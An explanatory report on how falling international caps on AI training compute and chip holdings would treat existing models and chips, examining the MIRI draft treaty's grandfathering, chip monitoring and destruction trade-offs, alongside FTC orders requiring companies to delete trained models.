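# What happens to existing AI models and chips when agreed limits on AI are lowered

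## Why limits on AI would fall, and what that leaves above them

Since 2023, some researchers and campaigners have proposed international agreements that would cap how much computation anyone may use to train an AI model, or how many AI chips anyone may hold outside inspected sites. Under most of these proposals, the parties would lower the cap over time. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, so a cap that holds AI at a certain level of capability this year will permit a higher level next year unless the parties lower it. Each time they do, some models and chips that were lawful under the old cap will be above the new one.

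When the limits fall, the parties have to decide what happens to existing models and chips that exceed the new ones. Owners might keep them, give them up in stages, or destroy them. Negotiators of treaties on warships, tanks, chemical weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals had to make the same decision about existing stock, and lawmakers have begun to make it for AI.

### Computation, chips and models

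A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. A developer trains the model by running huge quantities of text and other data through it and adjusting the weights. Training consists of simple arithmetic steps called floating-point operations, or FLOP, and the total number in a training run is its training compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares that total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's performance, in operations per second, would then be the car's speed.

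Training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, according to an estimate cited in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2023). The largest training runs have now probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and the training compute of the biggest models has grown about fivefold a year.

Inference is running a finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. One inference request needs far less computation than training. Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

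After the main training run and before a model is put to use, developers train it further on particular tasks or teach it to use tools. This post-training costs little compared with the main run, but according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, current methods improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would.

Regulators like to use training compute as a measure because developers can estimate it before a run starts, outsiders can in principle check it afterwards, and it rises roughly with a model's capabilities. Most laws that use it set a threshold above which developers have duties such as testing or reporting. A cap is stricter because it forbids training above the threshold.

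### The idea of a cap that moves down

An early statement of the idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. His article *The Open Letter on AI Doesn't Go Far Enough* (TIME, March 29, 2023) responded to an open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training. Yudkowsky wanted governments to shut down all large clusters of AI chips, set a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use in training, and "move it downward over the coming years to compensate for more efficient training algorithms". Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum discussed extracts under the article's other title, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. They argued mostly about his remark that states should be willing to bomb a rogue data center, and commented little on the falling ceiling.

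*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the treaty proposals made since 2023 and found thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Not all of these are strict caps. Tolga Bilge's draft, for instance, would reserve training above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory and ban it outright only above 2.5 × 10^25. The proposals recognise that the thresholds would need revising as algorithms improve. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's proposal would have the parties meet at least once a year to review its thresholds. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, writing about compute thresholds in regulation generally, thought they might need revising every couple of months.

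Some authors would instead build the revision into the unit of measurement. They want to define thresholds in "effective compute", indexed to a base year much as economists adjust prices for inflation, so a cap might read "10^25 FLOP at 2023 efficiency". The cap in ordinary FLOP would then fall automatically as methods improved. However, there is no agreed way to calculate the index, and published estimates of algorithmic progress suggest that the parties would struggle to find one.

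### How fast the same computation buys more

According to Barnett, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The top of that range is well above what most other sources give. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a factor of 2 to 6. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) pools four estimates into a baseline of about 2.5, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5, and notes that the sources differ by an order of magnitude.

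The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) covers only pre-training, the main run in which a model learns to predict text. Tadepalli's preferred estimate covers inference, the computation a model does when it is used. By that estimate, the computation needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions has fallen about 3.2-fold a year, after allowing for better hardware. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses the length of the tasks that models can complete, which also reflects post-training, and estimates about 3.5-fold a year. That is close to the pre-training figure, which is mildly reassuring, although the calculation relies on only two families of models.

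More of the uncertainty is statistical. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, on which GPT-4 stands at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. They then assumed that

C = k log F + b

where C is the score, F is training compute, k measures how much extra computation helps, and b captures the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from families of models that share one training recipe and differ mainly in size. Among leading models b rose by about 0.30 a year. With an average k of 0.168, that is worth as much as multiplying training compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

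Small changes in k change the estimate a lot, because k is in the denominator of an exponent. Meta's first two LLaMA families gave values of 0.18 and 0.20, which imply progress of about fivefold and fourfold a year. The LLaMA 3.1 family gave 0.12, which implies twentyfold. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of that result but had no strong reason to exclude it, so their full range runs from no progress to fiftyfold. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to ninefold.

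A yearly rate may also be the wrong thing to measure. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents extrapolated evidence that two innovations account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more at larger scale, so some of the apparently steady improvement over time may come from developers training ever bigger models.

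If so, the historical rate overstates how fast a cap would have to fall, because the cap would stop the growth in scale. An agreement might reduce the rate further by restricting research, which Barnett thinks is probably necessary for any restraint meant to last more than a few months. But AI systems now speed up AI research, and nobody can say with much confidence how that will affect the rate.

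### A cap of 10^25 FLOP, worked through

If progress is threefold a year, which is close to several of the estimates above, the parties must divide a cap of 10^25 FLOP by three every year to hold capability steady. The cap falls to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP after one year, 1.1 × 10^24 after two and 3.7 × 10^23 after three.

Suppose a developer lawfully trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, four-fifths of the cap, in the week the agreement takes effect. At the first annual review, the model's training compute is 2.4 times the new cap. After three years it is more than 21 times the cap, even though the owner has not changed the model.

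The same applies to a limit on hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would allow clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip, and 16 of those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit is meant to keep unmonitored clusters too small for a dangerous training run. If the same run needs a third as many chips each year, the limit has to drop to five chips after one year and to one after two. Someone who bought 16 chips in good faith would then be 11 over the limit after one year. These figures assume that the run takes no longer than before, and an owner willing to wait longer could use even fewer chips.

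The table gives the arithmetic for other rates, with caps that fall continuously.

| Yearly algorithmic progress | Training cap after 1 year (FLOP) | Training cap after 3 years (FLOP) | Time until a model of 8 × 10^24 FLOP is over the cap | Time until a 16-chip limit reaches one chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 4.0 × 10^24 | 6.4 × 10^23 | 3 months | 3 years |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 2.5 months | 2.5 years |
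| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 6 weeks | 19 months |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^19 | 3 weeks | 8 months |

The chip column matters most in the long run. A training cap can keep falling for a long time, but a limit of less than one chip bans unmonitored ownership. Barnett's end point is a world where a single consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and he expects governing AI through computation to be infeasible by then. On these numbers, a falling limit gives the parties a few years to do something else.

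### Why old models and old chips differ

A lower cap covers both existing models and existing chips, but the reason for lowering it applies fully only to the chips.

Let A(t) be the efficiency of the best available methods at time t. A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by A at the time of training, a product that stops changing when training ends. The model in the example was trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP at year-zero efficiency. It was safe enough for the parties to allow then, and better methods elsewhere do not make it more capable. But the output of a stock of chips depends on A today. If efficiency triples every year, then after three years 16 old chips can train a model that would have needed 432 of them at the start. The chips can also do more at inference if computation per correct answer keeps falling at the rate Tadepalli uses.

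So letting people keep old models looks low-risk, but letting them keep old chips without supervision looks risky. Barnett's plan follows this pattern. He would permit inference on existing systems, which he considers not catastrophically dangerous, but would move all but small clusters of chips into monitored data centers. He adds that continued use of existing models would make the restraint cheaper and easier to accept politically.

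The argument holds only while the old model stays unchanged. Its owner can apply new post-training methods to the old weights, and if algorithms improve threefold a year, post-training gains of 5 to 30 times equal one and a half to three years of algorithmic progress. The owner can also let the model compute for longer on each problem, which improves results without further training. Aguirre points out that building a capable system takes considerably less computation when a developer starts from an existing one, either by training it further or by using it to train a successor.

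Rule-makers therefore need to decide when a modified old model counts as a new one. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a covered model as new if it was trained further with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and as a derivative of the original if it was trained with less. That threshold would be useless under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, because an owner could use up to three times the cap to improve an old model.

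Another approach is to set the initial cap low enough to leave room for later improvement. Suppose the parties want no model to be more capable than one trained with 10^25 FLOP and no post-training. If they expect post-training to improve a model as much as a 30-fold increase in training compute would, they should cap the main training run at about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Existing models would then stay within the intended limit after upgrades, as long as the upgrades add no more than expected.

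The case for sparing old models weakens much more if the parties lower the cap because they misjudged the risk. They could easily misjudge it, since, as Scher and colleagues concede, nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. Abilities sometimes appear abruptly as models grow, and testers may miss them until someone finds the right prompt or fine-tunes the model. Suppose that evaluators discover, a year into the agreement, that a model trained with 7 × 10^24 FLOP at year-zero efficiency gives real help to someone building a biological weapon. The model of 8 × 10^24 FLOP was then probably too dangerous on the day its training finished, and an exemption for existing models would protect the models that prompted the cut.

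One cut can combine both reasons. Suppose the parties lower the cap from 10^25 to 2 × 10^24 FLOP after a year in which algorithms became three times as efficient. That progress accounts for a factor of three, and the remaining factor of about 1.7 reflects a revised view of the danger. With the algorithms available at the start of the year, matching a model at the new cap would have taken 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A model trained in the first week with 5 × 10^24 FLOP is therefore above the new cap but no more capable than what the parties still allow, so they can leave it alone. A model trained that same week with 8 × 10^24 FLOP is more capable than they now allow. If the agreement includes only the new figure, without the reasoning behind it, nobody can tell that the two models should be treated differently.

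### Keeping, retiring or destroying

Grandfathering lets owners keep what they have. The exemption may be permanent or last for a fixed period, and it may carry conditions, such as a ban on further training or a duty to move chips to a monitored site. Phased retirement withdraws existing models and chips in steps, by set dates or as they age. Destruction means scrapping the chips or deleting the weights, but an owner may be unable to prove that no copy of the weights survives.

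How each of these works depends first on the cut-off date, which decides what counts as existing. For a chip, it might be the date of manufacture, sale or installation. For a model, it might be the start of training, the end of training or the public release, which can be many months apart. Developers can estimate a run's training compute in advance, so they will usually know whether the model will exceed the limit.

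Someone also has to bear the burden of a lower limit. An owner who must scrap a working cluster loses its value unless the state pays compensation. If owners keep everything, the burden falls on the people exposed to the remaining risk and on newcomers, who are barred from acquiring what incumbents already have.

That inequality is smaller for models than it first appears, because when the cap falls exactly in line with algorithmic progress, a newcomer can use better methods to train a model as capable as the old cap allowed, with less computation. The lasting advantage goes to developers whose models already exceeded the cap when it was introduced. The largest runs are already above 10^26 FLOP, so a cap of 10^25 would immediately leave some developers with models trained on more than ten times the computation any rival could lawfully use. For chips, the advantage grows because a large exempted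 stock becomes more useful every year.

Compliance is easier to check for chips than for model weights. Inspectors can count the chips in a building they know about. But the weights of the largest open models take up only about one terabyte, and ordinary training already spreads copies across many machines.

Finally, people act before a lower limit takes effect. If existing chips and models are exempt, people have an incentive to acquire more of them, and a developer who expects a cap has a strong incentive to start a large training run early. Barnett warns that states expecting a global prohibition might stockpile chips to keep unmonitored capacity after it takes effect. Negotiators can weaken the incentive by setting a cut-off date earlier than the announcement, though this also affects buyers who didn't know a limit was coming.

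## The MIRI draft treaty of 2025: old models stay in use, old chips are monitored

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has fifteen articles, each with a commentary. It is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, until the risks are under control. Scher and colleagues think that may take decades. Meanwhile, they want the world to keep benefiting from existing AI, so the treaty would let existing models keep running and existing chips stay in private hands, under inspection.

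Two bodies would run the treaty. The Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would decide by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General whom the Council appoints, would set the technical rules and coordinate inspections.

### What owners may do with an old model

Article IV bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list. Anyone may train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without approval.

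Developers had passed the cap well before the draft appeared. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, including DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10^24, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting a limit below the existing maximum. Unlike that treaty, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of ships, the draft doesn't require anyone to delete a model.

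Old models can stay in use mostly because Article IV bans training runs and doesn't ban running finished models. The commentary argues that nobody could stop people from using many of these models, because their weights are already public. That is a good argument for open-weight models, but it doesn't apply to models that run only on their developers' servers, which a government could order the developers to switch off. For those models, the draft relies on the claim that existing AI is useful and safe enough to leave running.

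Owners may train an old model further with up to 10^23 FLOP. This is the limit for post-training, and Article II defines any training of an AI "created before this Agreement entered into force" as post-training. Without that rule, a developer could resume an old model's main training run and use up to another 10^24 FLOP. The draft doesn't define "created", so a developer halfway through a large run when the treaty takes effect could probably keep the latest saved version and train it with another 10^23 FLOP.

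10^23 FLOP is about 2% of the compute originally used to train gpt-oss-120B, and 0.1% of the compute for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. But post-training takes little compute for what it achieves, so a limit of 10^23 FLOP may prevent an owner from rebuilding an old model and still allow a large improvement to it.

The limit also appears to apply to each run separately. An owner could ask to train the same model five times, using 9 × 10^22 FLOP each time, and every run would be under the limit. Inspectors could refuse the third or fourth request, but the draft doesn't require them to add up the total. A stricter rule would count all the computation in a model's history, including the training of its base model. Under that rule, any further training of gpt-oss-120B would exceed the cap, including harmless work such as adapting it to another language.

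Small clusters are a bigger loophole. By the draft's figures, 16 H100 chips can do 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days, and the treaty allows clusters of that size outside declared facilities. The owner would have to report such a run in advance because it exceeds 10^22 FLOP, but nobody would be monitoring the cluster. The limit on further training of open-weight models therefore depends largely on the honesty of anyone with half a million dollars' worth of chips. The treaty doesn't limit better prompting, because prompting doesn't change a model's weights. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a new prompting method could make an old model perform much better on some critical test.

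### What happens to the chips

Article V requires every group of AI chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s to be in a facility declared to the Technical Body. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, if the network between them carries more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work on a job together. The draft treaty sets the limit at 16 partly because 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, and partly because few individuals own that many. A lower limit would also be harder to enforce. The draft describes data centers with 10,000 chips as probably easy to find, those with 1,000 as uncertain, and those with fewer than 100 as hard to find.

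Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at about 1,000 gigabytes, so they just fit on an undeclared cluster of that size. According to the commentary, the Technical Body might have to lower the limit to eight chips, which would leave 640 gigabytes. Some owners could then no longer run the largest old models privately without compressing them, even though the rules on models would not have changed.

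Each state has 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to find its covered clusters, list the chips and bring them into declared facilities. It must give the Technical Body a register with locations, quantities and serial numbers where available, and update it every 90 days. Large data centers can stay where they are, under the same owners. Owners of smaller clusters may have to send their chips to a shared facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. After that, nobody may move AI chips without the Technical Body's approval.

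Inspectors have to check that people use the chips only for permitted work. They may watch in person or through tamper-proof cameras, measure power use, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether it matches. They may also slow the connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training a model needs much faster connections than running one, so old chips on a slow network can stay in use for running old models but are close to useless for training new ones.

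If the Technical Body decides that inspectors can't tell what a group of chips is doing, Article VII requires the owner to power the chips off, and inspectors must keep confirming that they stay off. This could happen early, because Scher and colleagues believe that secure monitoring built into chips is two to five years away, although retrofitting chips already under tracking might take only one or two. Until the technology matures, they expect to need either continuous on-site inspection or a shutdown. Owners keep the chips they have powered off, but earn nothing from them as they age.

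Chips are destroyed mainly at the end of their life. Broken and surplus chips count as working chips until the Technical Body certifies their destruction, and owners may not scrap them without supervision or resell the parts without permission. Otherwise an owner could report a chip as scrap and then have it repaired. The treaty forces a state to give up working chips on a large scale only if it withdraws. A withdrawing state must give twelve months' notice and, under international supervision, either hand over its covered clusters or permanently disable them. The Council can also require a state that breaks the rules to surrender hardware.

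Chip production continues under the treaty, but Article VI allows the Council to limit it each year to what is needed to replace aging chips and expand modestly in approved uses. This optional limit is meant to prevent stockpiling, but it could also be used to phase out existing chips. The authors estimate that an AI chip lasts only a few years, so if the Council allowed no replacements, the stock would run down without anyone destroying a working chip. The commentary considers a complete production ban, but only as a fallback if monitoring new chips proves infeasible.

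### Who pays the owners

The treaty text does not require compensation. The commentary on Article V suggests that the US government might act under the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which lets it seize private property for public purposes if it pays appropriate compensation. An appendix suggests that governments could buy chips outright, or offer cheap electricity to owners who move them into monitored facilities. It also suggests that governments could buy broken chips at a reduced price to make sure they are destroyed.

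The Takings Clause clearly applies when the government seizes a chip. It is less clear what a company would receive if it had to switch its chips off, or if it kept its data center but could no longer train models there, even though it may have built the data center for training. Scher and colleagues leave compensation to each country, so an owner in one country might receive the full price while an owner in another receives nothing and has a strong reason to hide the chips.

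### Registering the largest data centers first

The commentary describes an alternative to a single deadline. States would declare data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller ones later. This gives inspectors time to build capacity, and it starts with the clusters that could break the cap fastest. Scher and colleagues concede that it also gives states more opportunities to hide chips and set up secret data centers.

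An appendix has a different timetable, with two years for the smallest covered clusters. This is hard to square with Article V, which gives every covered cluster 120 days. The difference matters because a small cluster can do a lot in two years. The draft assumes that each chip runs at half its peak speed in a low-precision number format, which comes to about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second, so

time in seconds = C / (n × 9.9 × 10^14)

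where C is the training compute in FLOP and n is the number of chips. The table applies this to the draft's cap and to a run of 10^26 FLOP, a scale that the largest runs have probably now passed. The prices follow from the draft's figure of $500,000 for 16 chips in 2025.

| H100-equivalents | Price of the chips (2025) | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Registered by (appendix) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
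| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | $310 million | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 12 days | 3.2 years | Day 10 |
| 100 | $3.1 million | 117 days | 32 years | Day 100 |
| 16 | $500,000 | 2 years | 200 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | $31,000 | 32 years | 3,200 years | Never |

Someone with just under 100 chips could finish one run of 10^24 FLOP within the 120 days of Article V. Under the appendix's timetable, the same owner could finish about six runs before the final deadline. A cluster of just under 1,000 chips has until day 100, which is enough time for eight runs.

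The appendix reduces the risk of hidden chips by requiring every owner to report on the first day, even if inspectors only get to the small clusters later. States also track their large clusters before the treaty takes effect, and people go to the major data centers on day one to stop anyone from carrying chips out. Most chips are in a few very large facilities, so inspectors would reach most of the world's capacity quickly. But Scher and colleagues argue elsewhere in the draft that the risk depends on the absolute number of chips that remain hidden, and a small share of a very large stock can still be a lot of chips.

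### Lowering the limits later

The draft treaty provides for changes to its limits. Under Article XIII, the Technical Body may test models trained under the treaty and use the results to decide whether the thresholds need revising. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can lower a threshold immediately. After thirty days, the change needs the Executive Council's approval to continue. If either the United States or China vetoes it, the old limit returns.

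If the Director-General lowers the limit on undeclared clusters from 16 chips to eight, a small company's 12 chips become a covered cluster, which Article V requires to be in a declared facility. The 120-day period for moving chips began when the treaty entered into force and would have ended long ago, and the draft provides no new one. The company can't split the chips between two offices, because Article V also forbids breaking up a cluster to escape the rule. Read literally, the draft would put the company's government in breach at once, over an emergency limit that may lapse within a month. Negotiators could easily solve this by adding a transition period for each cut.

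The draft has a larger gap for models. None of its fifteen articles or appendices covers a model that was trained lawfully under the treaty but exceeds a cap lowered later. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^23 FLOP two months after the treaty takes effect, with the inspectors' written approval. A year later algorithms have improved threefold, and the parties lower the cap to about 3.3 × 10^23, which puts the model at 2.4 times the cap. Article II's special rule for old models applies only to those that existed when the treaty entered into force. Article IV restricts training runs, and this one ended lawfully. The tests in Article XIII can lead to a new threshold, but the article provides no power to withdraw the model that the Technical Body tested. One long appendix is about finding chips, and another describes a possible path to the treaty in six stages, from confidence-building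 to the safe development of superintelligence, without mentioning models caught by a lower cap.

The closest provision is Article XV, on withdrawal. A state that leaves must help the others confirm that it will be unable to "develop, train, post-train, or deploy" dangerous AI systems, including systems above the treaty's thresholds. This is the only place where the draft applies a threshold to the use of a finished model, and the duty does not apply to states that stay in the treaty.

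The developer therefore keeps the model by default and may train it further within the post-training limit. That is the right result when the parties lower the cap only to keep up with better algorithms. But if the Technical Body's tests showed that the model gives real help to someone making a biological weapon, the Director-General could lower the cap the same day to prevent other developers from training a similar model, and the original would still stay in use.

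The Technical Body has some room to interpret the rules, because it may elaborate the list of "dangerous AI activities", which the draft defines as activities that substantially raise the risk of someone creating superintelligence. Running a model that speeds up AI research could count as one. Running a model that helps with a biological weapon probably wouldn't, because that doesn't bring anyone closer to superintelligence. The Council could amend the treaty, but only by consensus, so a government on the Council could block an amendment that would restrict its own company's model.

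Under the thirty-day rule, if an emergency cut required owners to delete models, they might lose models that the Council allows again a month later. Deletion would also be very hard to verify. Suspending use of the models until the Council votes would make more sense.

### The case for destroying the chips

The most serious objection to the draft's treatment of hardware, which Scher and colleagues raise themselves, is that a country that abandons the treaty could use the surviving chips to build a dangerous system before anyone can stop it. They think the same country might need a decade or more to rebuild the necessary infrastructure if the parties dismantled both the existing chips and the factories that make them.

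A data center with 100,000 chips could pass the cap of 10^24 FLOP in less than three hours. That figure somewhat overstates the risk, because MIRI set the cap below the level at which it expects danger. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take 12 days on the same chips, and 10^27 would take about four months. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the equivalent of a 10^26 run would take only about 10 hours after three years. Keeping the chips is therefore much safer if the treaty's restrictions on AI research succeed in slowing this progress.

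The draft's procedures look slow compared with these numbers. A state accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. A surprise inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States and China can each block an inspection of their own sites. Once the Council agrees, the state has another 24 hours to give inspectors access. A 100,000-chip cluster could finish half of a 10^26 run while the state is still acknowledging and explaining the complaint.

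Scher and colleagues reply that strong verification and the political will to enforce the treaty should together be enough to stop a rogue state. They don't think the extra breakout time is clearly worth the loss of all AI chips. This is partly convincing, because inspectors would already be inside the declared data centers. A government would have to throw them out and probably rebuild the slowed network before it could start training, which would take time and attract attention. In an emergency, states can skip the complaints procedure. Article XII allows them to sabotage the training or attack the data center, as a last resort.

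That makes the reply depend heavily on a willingness to use force quickly against a state that may have nuclear weapons. The draft mentions other ways to gain time. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's clusters, or build chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing a licence. They could also put important data centers in third countries, where others could seize them. The draft does not adopt these options because it is meant to include only minimal deterrents. If the chips are to stay, at least one of the options seems worth the extra trouble.

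Destruction works only on chips that inspectors know about. The draft estimates that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. At the 2025 price, these cost between $3 billion and $31 billion. If the parties destroyed every declared chip but missed a hidden stock of that size, its holder would have an enormous advantage.

The cost of destroying the declared stock grows in the same proportion, at about $31 billion for every million H100-equivalents. That figure excludes buildings and power supply, and assumes that owners receive the 2025 purchase price for their chips. Owners of older chips could reasonably expect less, because chips soon need replacing. People would also lose the services that depend on running existing models at scale, which are probably worth more than the hardware.

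Even so, the expense of scrapping chips matters less than whether demanding it would prevent a treaty. Anyone who takes a 10% risk of human extinction seriously, as MIRI asks governments to do, would scrap the chips if that were the only way to avoid it. Suppose the risk is 10% without a treaty, 2% under a treaty that keeps the chips, and 1% under one that destroys them. If the chance of agreement is q when owners keep their chips and r when they must destroy them, the first treaty lowers the risk by 8q percentage points on average and the second by 9r. Demanding destruction is then better only if r is more than eight-ninths of q, so a modest loss of political support would be enough to make keeping the chips the better choice.

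These numbers are invented, and the answer changes if verification is weaker. If the risk under the treaty that keeps the chips is 5%, destroying them is the better choice as long as r is more than five-ninths of q. So a negotiator who doubts that inspectors could catch a violation in time should be willing to lose a good deal of support for the treaty in order to have the chips destroyed. The MIRI draft treaty rests on more optimistic assumptions about inspection, which is why it keeps the chips and has them monitored.

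### Whether existing models are still safe to run

The draft lets people run old models because, as of August 2025, it wasn't obvious that merely using them could bring superintelligence much closer. In 2026 Barnett relied on the stronger premise that existing systems are not catastrophically dangerous.

In September 2026 OpenAI rated its model GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's own risk framework. That rating concerns a model's ability to attack computer systems. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can directly cause catastrophic harm or substantially help to develop a system that can, or if someone could modify it to do either. A model could be extremely good at hacking without meeting Barnett's definition, so OpenAI's rating doesn't settle whether GPT-6 Astra meets it.

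But a developer has put one of its own models in the top category for a form of harm that could be very large, which makes it hard to keep treating all existing models as safe. The premise may still be right for the 50 to 100 models that the authors counted in mid-2025. Someone would have to check models made since then individually, and the draft provides no way to do that because its tests are for models trained under the treaty.

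The draft treaty protects models that exist when it enters into force, so each month of delay adds newer and more capable models to the protected group. If the treaty took effect today, Astra would count as an old model, and its owner could run it indefinitely and train it further with up to 10^23 FLOP. An earlier cut-off date would prevent this, as would an exception for models that fail a safety test.

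The parties would then have to enforce any exception. Barnett suggests two ways to monitor inference. Inspectors could look for prohibited work, such as designing biological weapons or doing AI research, or they could confirm that chips run only models from an approved list. He would also keep the developer under surveillance so that nobody takes the weights elsewhere, though he warns that someone may already have done so. This looks possible, if intrusive, for a model that runs only in a few large data centers. But Barnett thinks a dangerous model would very likely run on fewer than 16 chips, so the 16-chip limit would not help if the weights became public. The parties would then have to find and monitor very small clusters, and under the draft's timetable, single chips are expected never to be registered.

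### How other proposals treat existing systems

Several other proposals also limit the development of new models. According to the summary by Scholefield and colleagues, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would allow only a single international body, the Multinational AGI Consortium, to develop models above 10^24 FLOP. Their paper *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) puts the idea of a cap into treaty form. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues would prohibit development above an "unacceptable" level of risk until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist. As described, these thresholds determine who may build a model but don't specify what an owner may do with an existing model that exceeds them.

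The order in which countries adopt a cap can also matter. *Taking control* (2023) recommends that the United States and the United Kingdom each introduce a national cap immediately, with a global one to follow. If the rules exempt existing models, companies in those two countries must stop training new large models first. Companies elsewhere can continue until the global cap arrives, then claim the exemption for every model they have trained. A treaty could remove this advantage by using the date of the first national cap as the cut-off for all countries.

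Rules about what a system can do, or about how people run it, are easier to apply to old models. The 2024 plan *A Narrow Path* takes the first approach. Its conditions include that no AI should improve other AIs or be able to break out of its environment, and a model of any age can violate either one. Aguirre takes the second approach, proposing hard limits on the computation used to run neural networks as well as to train them. Under a limit on running, an owner could keep an old model but might have to run it more slowly or on fewer chips. If the parties later lowered that limit, they could apply it without knowing when the model was trained.

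## Orders to delete trained models, and whether deletion can be verified

The MIRI draft lets people keep running old models, so enforcing it doesn't require proof that a model has been destroyed. Regulators in the United States and South Korea have already ordered companies to destroy trained models, such as ones that recognise faces or score customers, because the companies had obtained or used personal data improperly. These models were far less capable than a superintelligence, but the cases show what a legal duty to delete a model looks like and how much it depends on trusting the owner to comply.

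### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law in the United States, settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had switched on face recognition for most users without letting them turn it off, and that it had promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts but kept them. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and the models it had built with users' pictures. Two lawyers, Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021), wrote that this was apparently the first time the FTC had required a company to delete what it had developed from improperly obtained data, as well as the data.

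The next case concerned Kurbo, a health-tracking program for children run by WW International, formerly Weight Watchers. The companies had allegedly collected data from children under 13 without the legally required parental notice and consent. The FTC says a federal court approved the order on March 3, 2022. In December 2023 the FTC filed a settlement with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used face recognition in its stores. The table lists the main terms that apply to models.

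| Order | What the company had to destroy | Deadline | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum (2021) | Any model or algorithm developed wholly or partly with biometric data from Ever's users | 90 days | Sworn statement |
| WW and Kurbo (2022) | Any model or algorithm developed wholly or partly with personal data collected from children through Kurbo | 90 days | Sworn statement |
| Rite Aid (2023) | Photos and videos used for face recognition, and any data, models or algorithms derived wholly or partly from them | 45 days | Sworn statement |

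The words "wholly or partly" make these orders broad. If one photo in a hundred came from the wrong source, the company must still delete the whole model. A narrower order would be hard to carry out, because training mixes the influence of every photo into the same set of weights.

Under the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Everalbum, a false sworn statement is perjury. FTC staff can demand records, which the company must produce within ten days, and can interview anyone at the company who agrees to talk. They may also pose as customers. The order normally lasts twenty years. It doesn't provide for a search of the company's servers for leftover copies.

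The order also let Everalbum keep a model if another law or a court required it to, for example as evidence in a lawsuit. The company then had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and why, and delete it within 30 days after that requirement ended. A treaty would probably need a similar exception, since an owner who sues for compensation may need the model to show what it was worth.

Rite Aid had to deal with copies outside the company too. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, it had 60 days to identify the third parties that had received the photos or any models derived from them, tell them to delete everything, and demand written confirmation. It then had to forward their replies to the FTC. Government entities were exempt, so Rite Aid did not have to contact a police department that had received the material. This gap is tolerable in a consumer case, but in an arms control agreement other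 countries would worry most about the government's own copy.

### Later orders and court rulings

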